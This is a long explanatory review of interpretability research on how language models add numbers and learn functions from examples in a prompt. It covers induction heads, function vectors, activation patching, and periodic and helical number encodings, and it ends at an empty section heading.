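# How language models do arithmetic and learn functions from examples in the prompt: the mechanisms found inside them

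## The question, and the methods used to answer it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Many models can also learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers call this in-context learning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produce which behaviour. Arithmetic suits this work well because each prompt has one right answer and an experimenter can vary the prompt one digit at a time.

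Consider three prompts:

- "A B … A", a sequence that has started to repeat, which a model will usually continue with B;
- "3+4=", which calls for 7;
- "2→5, 7→10, 4→", which also calls for 7, although nothing in the prompt mentions addition.

The prompt with the arrows resembles both of the others. The model has to find the rule earlier in the text, as it does the B in the repeated sequence, and it has to add 3 and 4, as in the sum. The question is whether one mechanism handles all three prompts.

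In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that most in-context learning in large models might come from induction heads. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Their evidence was strong and causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. Literal copying can't fully explain the arrow example, because it would promote 5 and 10, the tokens that followed earlier arrows, and the correct answer is 7. Olsson and colleagues also allowed for a looser, "fuzzy" kind of matching, so the example doesn't refute their hypothesis, but how the model produces the 7 still needs explaining.

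The question comes apart into three:

1. Extraction: how does the rule get from the examples to the place where the model must answer?
2. Computation: once the rule and the new number are both there, how does the model work out the answer?
3. Sharing: are the components that do either job the ones that continue repeated patterns?

A model can continue a repeated sequence with almost no computation, because the answer is already in the prompt. In a sum, the plus sign specifies the operation, so the model has to compute the answer but has almost nothing to extract. The arrow examples require both extracting a rule and computing with it. A model could in principle use its copying machinery for the first step and whatever it uses for "3+4=" for the second.

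This report covers the computation a language model does in a single pass through the network, from reading a prompt to producing the next token. It excludes reasoning that a model writes out step by step. Most of the models researchers have studied this way are small transformers trained for the purpose or open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Both are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

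### What "the same circuit" can mean

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Two tasks might share a circuit in at least three senses, which are easy to confuse.

Two tasks might use the same parts, meaning the same heads and neurons. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) measure this overlap in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by dividing the number of connections that appear in both circuits by the number that appear in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The result depends heavily on the size of the unit being compared. With one discovery method, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.62 to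 1.00 between any two tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models when the unit is a whole component. When the unit is a single neuron, overlap never exceeds 0.12 in any model tested.

They might instead use the same algorithm in different attention heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) describes a circuit that infers an unexpected "add one" from examples. Its structure resembles that of induction heads, but it passes along a function instead of a token. Barez and colleagues mention a related distinction for whole models. Separately trained models show "weak universality" if they converge on the same algorithm and "strong universality" if they converge on the same internal representations. There is better evidence for weak universality. Even within one model, the parts that implement an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

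Or they might reuse the same function, meaning that a unit shaped by training for one job does that job again when a different task needs it. In the arrow example, the model would infer "+3" and then pass 3 and 4 to the same components that answer "3+4=". Shared parts alone don't establish reuse, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An experimenter would have to disrupt the components that add and check that the model makes matching errors on both tasks.

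*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single task can have circuits with no parts in common. If so, low overlap between the circuits found for two tasks is weaker evidence of separate machinery than it looks, since the search may have picked different circuits from a larger set.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens. These are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Meta's Llama-3 has a single token for 123, while Gemma-2 takes it digit by digit. Each token position then has its own vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

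h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream on entry. Applied layer after layer, this makes the vector at any depth the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier components have added. The additive form is a great convenience for experimenters, because one component's contribution is a separate term that they can remove or exchange.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions to get weights that add up to one, which determine how much it reads from each position. It sums the values using those weights, applies another linear map, and writes the result into the current position's residual stream. For example, at the last arrow in "2→5,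 7→10, 4→", a head might put most of its weight on 5 and 10 and write information derived from them.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each one expands the vector at that position into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back down. Because MLP layers don't move information between positions, information about the examples can reach the last arrow only through attention heads, so extraction must involve heads. Computation could happen in heads, MLP layers or both.

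At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Many of the experiments track the difference between two logits, such as those for the tokens 6 and 7.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Looking at activations (the values that components compute on a given prompt) doesn't reveal which of them matter. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run into another. Ye and colleagues applied the idea to Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts like these:

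- ordinary: "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3="
- altered: "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3="

The correct answer is 6 for the ordinary prompt and 7 for the altered one. The real prompts had 4 or 16 examples. In a separate accuracy test, Ye and colleagues made sure that the correct answer never matched the answer to any example, so a model could not get it right by copying.

1. Run the ordinary prompt and save the activations.
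2. Run the altered prompt, but overwrite one component's output, say that of a single head at the final "=", with the saved version.
3. Check whether the answer moves from 7 back towards 6.
4. Undo the change and go on to the next component.

To measure the movement, Ye and colleagues take F, the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. In their evaluation of the finished circuit F was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones, a gap of 8.43. They express the effect of a patch as a share of that gap:

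r = (F_patched − F_altered) / (F_altered − F_ordinary)

If the patch leaves F unchanged, r is 0. If it returns the model fully to ordinary addition, r is −100%. A patch that raised F from −1.26 to about 2.95 would give an r of −50%.

A patch of this kind affects every later component that takes the changed value as input, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through another component. Path patching can make this distinction because the experimenter lets the replaced activation reach only a chosen target, such as the logits or the value input of one later head, records the target's resulting value, and inserts only that value into the altered run. Ye and colleagues started with the logits as the target, found the heads that directly affect them, then made those heads the targets and worked backwards.

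Both prompts end in "3+3=", so a component that only computes the 6 does the same thing in both runs, and swapping its output changes nothing. This pair of prompts can help show how the model extracts "+1", but it reveals very little about how the model adds. Looking for the components that add requires prompts with different numbers, such as "10 + 50 =" and "27 + 13 =", which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) pair in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. More generally, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a positive result concerns the difference between the two prompts and holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

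The direction of copying matters too. Moving ordinary activations into the altered run shows which components the model needs to answer 7, while moving altered activations into the ordinary run shows which are enough to produce that answer. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, so the test of need misses both. The test of sufficiency misses heads that only work together, because copying in just one has no effect. Real models do have redundancy, including backup heads that become active when an experimenter disrupts the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a head can matter much more than its patching score suggests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and of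 corrupted prompt can also change the conclusion.

Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and zeroing or averaging tends to push the model further from its normal states than a swap between similar prompts does. A result is therefore more convincing when all three versions agree. When Ye and colleagues ablated six heads in Gemma-2, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0% with all three versions. Ablating six random heads made little difference.

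### What a probe shows, and how much a circuit explains

A linear probe is a simple model, trained separately, that predicts some quantity from an activation by taking a weighted sum of its entries. If it predicts well, the activation contains information about the quantity, but this doesn't show that the language model uses that information. Later components may never use it, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the quantity.

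Probe results are especially easy to misread in studies of arithmetic, because the probe itself can do the addition. If linear probes can recover two numbers, a and b, from an activation, adding the probes' weights gives a third linear probe that recovers a+b perfectly, even if the model never added them. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probe results as hypotheses and testing them by intervention, for instance by erasing the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's output changes. An unchanged output is still inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information.

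For a proposed circuit the standard measure is faithfulness. The experimenter leaves the circuit alone, disables everything outside it (usually by patching in activations from a corrupted prompt) and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is a score such as a logit difference, and "empty" means that the circuit is disabled as well. Ye and colleagues used the ordinary prompt's score, 7.17, as the empty value. On the altered prompt, the full model scored −1.26 and their circuit alone scored 0.56, so faithfulness was (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26), or 78.4%. That is near the top of the 60–80% range that Barez and colleagues call typical. But although the circuit recovered most of the gap, its positive score means it still slightly favoured 6, which the full model did not.

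The same measure can test whether two tasks share a mechanism. Researchers keep only the connections found for one task, run the model on prompts from another, and measure how much of the model's behavior is preserved. Kisako and colleagues use this test as well as counting overlapping connections, because two circuits with few connections in common may still support each other's tasks. Rai and colleagues tried it on two of the three opening prompts in Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, keeping 5% of the model's connections each time. The circuit for sums scored 0.92 on sums and 0.34 on repeated sequences. The circuit for repeated sequences scored 0.74 on its own task and 0.55 on sums. These scores suggest two partly overlapping mechanisms. But when Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using an even mixture of both kinds of prompt, they found one that scored 0.90 on sums and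 0.73 on sequences, so a faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism.

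## How language models continue patterns: copying heads and task vectors

Researchers understand the repeated sequence best of the three opening prompts. Two attention heads in different layers, together called an induction circuit, can continue it.

### The induction circuit

Take the tokens "lamp frog seven lamp", which a model should continue with "frog".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at "frog" now records that the token is "frog" and that "lamp" came before it.
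2. In a later layer, at the second "lamp", an induction head produces a query that matches any position whose predecessor was "lamp". The key at "frog" matches.
3. The induction head therefore puts most of its attention on "frog", copies that token's identity to the current position and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the second "lamp" can't be matched to "frog" until the first head has copied information about the earlier "lamp" to the position of "frog". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP layers, and could identify the whole procedure from its weights. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. The second layer compares the current token with what the first layer retrieved. Because the circuit compares tokens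 with each other instead of storing a list of pairs, it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers feed it a string of random tokens twice over and measure where each head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. Their score amounts to

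induction score = (1/50) Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed its first occurrence. In the example above, that is the weight from the second "lamp" to "frog". A head that always attends there scores 1. Random tokens are useful because a head can't get a high score by relying on meaning or on common phrases.

The score measures only attention. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head could meet the attention condition but pass on something other than the token, and this possibility matters for the arrow prompt.

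### The hypothesis of 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture in ways that shifted when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted by the same amount. In small models, disabling the heads after training removed much of the in-context learning. The researchers presented these results as evidence for the hypothesis that induction heads drive most in-context learning.

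They used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than learning a task from examples. They measured it by taking the model's loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracting the loss at the 50th. Loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, so a model that uses context well has a lower loss on late tokens than on early ones. They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

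In the "fuzzy" version of the hypothesis, heads complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some internal space. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that copy literally also seemed to take part in more abstract pattern-matching. But the fuzzy version explains little unless it specifies which kind of resemblance matters. In "2→5, 7→10, 4→", the correct answer, 7, is a number like 5 and 10, but so are 6 and 8.

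### Function vectors

In 2023 two groups independently reported a different mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested whether a model compresses the examples in its prompt into a single vector. One of their prompts is "Apple→Red, Lime→Green, Corn→", which a model continues with "Yellow".

1. Run the two examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum→", and save the residual stream at the last arrow partway through the network.
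2. Run "Corn→" with no examples, and overwrite the vector at its arrow with the saved one, at the same layer.
3. Check whether the model still answers "Yellow".

The saved vector can't contain the answer for corn, because corn was not in the first prompt. The second run has access to the examples only through the vector. Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% when the model had neither examples nor vector. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense but inserted a vector for turning them into "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They left open whether the same would hold for harder tasks such as arithmetic problems.

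Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task, say antonyms. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" might become "hot: slow, fast: cold, good:", which makes the task hard to infer. Finally they ran the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts:

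function vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A head scores highly if its average output on the task makes the right answer, here "bad", more likely despite the useless examples. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten of 448 heads with the highest scores across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

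They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of prompts with no examples, about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only queries that the model gets right when it has ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors without shuffled prompts, from each head's task-specific deviations, so more than one method can find them.

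A function vector is an average over many different queries, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. Adding it in the late layers also has much less effect, so Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. The arrow prompt seems to need the same two stages. A vector for "+3" would supply the result of the extraction step, and later components would still have to add 3 to 4. A later section covers the three heads that do most of the extraction in such add-k tasks.

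### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

By 2023, there were two candidate mechanisms for in-context learning: induction heads and function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave every head an induction score and a function vector score, and took the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. The scores are still related, since in most models the function vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank similarly high on the function vector score.

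This correlation complicates any ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task given a few examples, here ten) fell by more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed heads also carried function vectors. They repeated the experiment "with exclusion", sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and the other way round. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Only in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, did the two kinds of head matter about equally.

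The comparison is slightly unfair to induction heads. The function vector score selects heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score selects them by where they attend in random text, so we would expect the function vector heads to matter more for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by measuring accuracy on 19 tasks not used for scoring. The difference in selection also can't explain why induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

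When they repeated the ablations with the measure from 2022, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the ranking reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using one name for two quantities. Olsson and colleagues had shown that induction heads matter for predicting later tokens in long texts, but many readers took this as a result about learning tasks from examples.

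Copying has a large effect on the loss because ordinary text often repeats itself. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in its training data by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. When the loss difference was computed only at positions where this copying fails, the sudden improvement early in training disappeared.

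They also trained two models of 1 billion parameters from scratch, one normally and one with no training signal from those copyable tokens. The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. A control model, which ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, was almost as good at this as the normal model at the point in training where the two were compared. On 34 tasks whose answers can't simply be copied from the examples, the model trained without copyable tokens scored 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some of those tasks have so few possible answers that the right one can appear in the examples by chance. Excluding such cases, the model trained without copyable tokens scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models are weak, and the main results come from one training run each. But suppressing most of the copying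 did not prevent the other kind of learning, and Şahin and colleagues found that function vector heads still formed.

Yin and Steinhardt examined training checkpoints of seven Pythia models and saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. They found no heads that changed from function vector heads to induction heads. They conjecture either that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors, or that these heads combine induction with something else and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Some function vector heads never had a high induction score, which counts against the first conjecture, and removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy, which counts against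 the second. The experiment by Şahin and colleagues also counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, but it suppressed copying without eliminating it, and a few weak induction heads may be enough for function vector heads to form.

A high induction score is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on a head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, induction activity appeared in earlier layers and in slightly more heads than in models trained only on natural text. Few-shot performance did not reliably improve, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of tasks from Todd and colleagues. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 0.13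 billion parameters, average performance on those tasks fell by 22.6% in the natural-text model and by 4.9% in the one trained on repeated strings. The figures at this size are noisy (removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its score by 17%), but the natural-text model also lost more at 1 billion parameters, 19.5% compared with 14.5%. These results suggest that training on repeated strings produced redundant induction heads, none of which the model needed much. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from the removal, so the drops may overstate the importance of copying itself.

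### The grid-tracing dispute

Induction can also explain behaviour that looks more sophisticated. In 2025 Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid, took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, and gave a model the list of words visited without mentioning the grid. After about a thousand words, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters put roughly 90% of its probability on valid next steps. Its internal vectors for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid when projected onto two dimensions. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid and that this let it do the task.

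Arditi (2026) gave a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" once followed "apple" in the walk, then "bird" is a neighbour of "apple" and always a valid next step from it. A model can therefore do the task by recalling earlier pairs, without representing the grid. When Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30, while disabling 32 random heads left it near 0.85.

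The grid-shaped picture remained when the induction heads were gone, but it broke up without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour. In a small simulation he gave each word a random vector eᵢ and applied one step of mixing:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

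The random vectors showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it. In Arditi's explanation, the grid is a by-product of the first half of the induction circuit. He acknowledges that this doesn't account for why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, replied that copying explains only part of the behaviour. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both shapes in separate subspaces of the same model's activations, where they would expect copying to produce a single blend. They also patched activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which promoted grid steps that never occurred in the ring prompt. Copying could also explain this result, because the patched activation came from a long walk on the grid, where induction heads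 would already have found those steps. Steering gives better evidence. Adding an average "grid minus ring" direction to new ring prompts moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid, although steps absent from the prompt were much harder to shift. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and some representation of the graph work in parallel. Both sides accept that induction contributes, but whether the model uses the grid-like geometry for anything is still an open question.

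### How examples combine into a function vector

In the arrow prompt, unlike the grid task, the model has to carry a rule from several examples to the last arrow. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, mapped this flow in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on five tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming a country's capital. They began with the simplest possible route, in which each example's input passes information to its own output (from 2 to 5, and from 7 to 10), and the last separator, equivalent to the final arrow, collects information from all the outputs and from the query. They tested this route by replacing the information on every other path with activations from a prompt of random words.

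This route alone kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities. When information could also flow between examples, mostly from each one to the next, all five tasks reached at least 90% with ten examples. The same routes also worked in the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The exchange between examples happens mainly in the lower layers. The collection happens mainly in the middle and upper layers, and function vector heads do much of it.

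Bakalova and colleagues then tested what information these paths carry. Replacing it with information from other valid examples of the same task did not hurt performance, so the last position depends on the task, not on the particular words in the examples. Pairing countries with the wrong capitals destroyed performance. Of the five tasks, only matching athletes to their sports worked without correct pairings, as long as the examples contained people and sports.

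The collecting step doesn't behave like ordinary induction. If it did, the last position should attend most to examples whose inputs resemble the query, but swapping in attention queries or keys from other valid prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. The heads still attend where an induction head would, because the current token is a separator and they attend to the tokens that followed earlier separators (5 and 10 in the arrow prompt). A head could therefore use induction's matching step but pass on the rule instead of the token, as the function induction heads in off-by-one addition do.

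Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how the contributions combine. They blocked attention so that the last position could see only the query and one example, and extracted a function vector vᵢ for each example in turn. The vector for the full prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The reconstructed and full vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Injecting the reconstructed vector recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. Some of this follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions. It is more surprising that one set of weights, fixed by the examples' order, worked across a batch of prompts. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had made a similar conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context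 Learning*, that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and acts like a single representative example.

A plain sum works less well when examples are ambiguous. For example, "2→4" fits both "add 2" and "double". Bakalova and colleagues created the same ambiguity in a past-tense task with verbs such as "put", whose past and present forms are the same, so the example also fits "copy the word". When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still produced the past tense 95% of the time. Without exchange between examples, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the errors were copies. Wang and colleagues found that the exchange works mainly by changing where the function vector heads attend. In a similar test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Of the heads' attention to the examples, those three received 61% with the exchange and 32% without it.

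## How numbers are encoded inside a language model

Once a model has inferred "+3" from the arrow prompt, it still has to add 3 to 4, so it needs numbers in a form it can compute with. Each token enters the network as a vector, called its embedding, which the model learned during training. Researchers have found a regular and largely periodic structure in the vectors for numbers. This structure comes from training, since nothing in the architecture makes the embedding of "14" more similar to that of "15" than to that of "lamp".

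### Encoding 14 with four periods

A Fourier feature is a direction in activation space along which a number n varies as cos(2πn/T) or sin(2πn/T), for some period T. A cosine and a sine with the same period place n on a circle, at an angle of 360° × n/T, so n and n + T land on the same point. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the code for 14 is:

| Period | Angle | Cosine, sine | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
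| 2 | 0° | 1.00, 0.00 | parity: the number is even |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31, −0.95 | the last digit is 4 or 9 |
| 10 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | the last digit is 4 |
| 100 | 50.4° | 0.64, 0.77 | rough size: somewhere near 14 |

The period-100 circle could in principle identify every number from 0 to 99 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbours are 36° apart on the period-10 circle and opposite each other on the period-2 circle. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 14 from 24, because both numbers have the same position on all three, but the period-100 circle easily can. Periods 2 and 5 repeat the information in period 10 with wider spacing.

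Researchers find such periods by lining up the vectors in numerical order and applying a discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary at each period. A period that stands out from its neighbours appears as a spike. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many pretrained models (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on addition and gave it the problem "Put together 15 and 93". A few waves accounted for most of the pattern in its logits. A wave of period 2 raised the logits of all even numbers, while a wave of period 520 favoured numbers near the correct answer, 108, without singling it out. The five largest waves together peaked at 108.

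### The number helix

Periodic features aren't the whole code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3.1. In GPT-J, the direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 vary most turned out to follow the number itself in a nearly straight line. They therefore modelled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

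h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix that gives each of the nine terms its own direction in the residual stream. The linear term and one circle would trace an ordinary helix, a circle that climbs as a grows. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles and one shared linear term a generalised helix.

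To fit it, they ran sums a + b with numbers from 0 to 99 and saved the residual stream at a. They reduced these vectors to the 100 dimensions with the most variation and found C by linear regression. Since a good fit doesn't establish that the model uses the helix, they tested it by patching. They ran a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, replaced the vector at a′ with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how far the logit of the original answer, a + b, rose. These are the results for GPT-J, at the best layer for each kind of replacement:

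| What replaced the vector at a′ | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The real vector for a | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles, without the linear term | 6.83 |
| The nine dimensions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine numbers calculated from *a* thus had most of the effect of a vector with 4,096 entries. The small gap between the helix and the circles suggests that addition relies mainly on the periodic part. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not. Deleting the helix's dimensions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

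The helix did less well on other tasks. On three of five, including multiplying by 1.5, the nine most variable dimensions did better, so the vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region, with a sharp jump at 100. The spike at period 2 appeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark transformed 360 numbers but not when they used 361, so the causal tests are better evidence for period 2 than the spectrum is.

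### One circle per digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes Llama-3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored each number as a point on a line, we would expect near misses instead.

Researchers trained a separate probe for each digit in Llama-3 and in Mistral 7B, which processes numbers one digit at a time. Each probe maps the residual stream onto a circle with ten evenly spaced points. On numbers held out from training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama-3 and 92% in Mistral. Probes using other bases were typically right no more than 20% of the time, although base 5 was an exception. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 points was right less than 1% of the time.

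Levy and Geva then edited the digits inside the model. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", they rotated the circle for the tens digit by 180°, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. Llama-3 gave exactly the intended answer in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the many failures suggest that the model has other copies of the number, or that some information had already passed to other parts of the model before the edit.

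For numbers below 100, the digit code and the helix are largely compatible. The circle for the units digit is simply the helix's period-10 circle. For the tens digit, write a = 10t + u. The angle on the period-100 circle is then

3.6° × a = 36° × t + 3.6° × u

so the tens digit t sets the angle in large steps and the units digit u shifts it by at most 32.4°. Turn the circle back by 16.2°, and every number lies within 16.2° of the point for its tens digit. Those points are 36° apart, so a probe could read the tens digit from a noiseless helix without error. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

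The two descriptions differ for pairs such as 19 and 20, which are 3.6° apart on the smooth period-100 circle but 36° apart on a circle for the tens digit. The smooth version can help a model learn to add. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) added a term to the training loss that pulls a model's number vectors towards a chosen shape. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, a helix raised accuracy on new sums, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers placed on it in shuffled order hurt learning, so the benefit depended on each number being in the right place.

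Levy and Geva's failure to read whole values can be explained by their probe, which placed numbers on a circle with 2,000 points, where neighbours are only 0.18° apart. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead used a probe that combines many sine waves. It recovered the exact value of unseen numbers from their embeddings with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models they tried, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the same kind of encoding in later layers and for numbers that appear in ordinary prose. When a number spanned several tokens, the vector at the last token also encoded the preceding piece of the number, which their probe recovered with 99% accuracy, but information about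 earlier pieces faded quickly.

Language models may have a separate code for a number's rough size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicts the logarithm of a number almost perfectly on artificial prompts, but explains only about half the variation for numbers in scientific papers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the distance between two number vectors depends more on the numbers' ratio than on their difference, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. Every number above 15 that Cacioli tested was a multiple of 10. Such a set can hardly reveal periods of 2, 5 or 10, so the result is not evidence against periodic features.

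### Spikes without decodable digits

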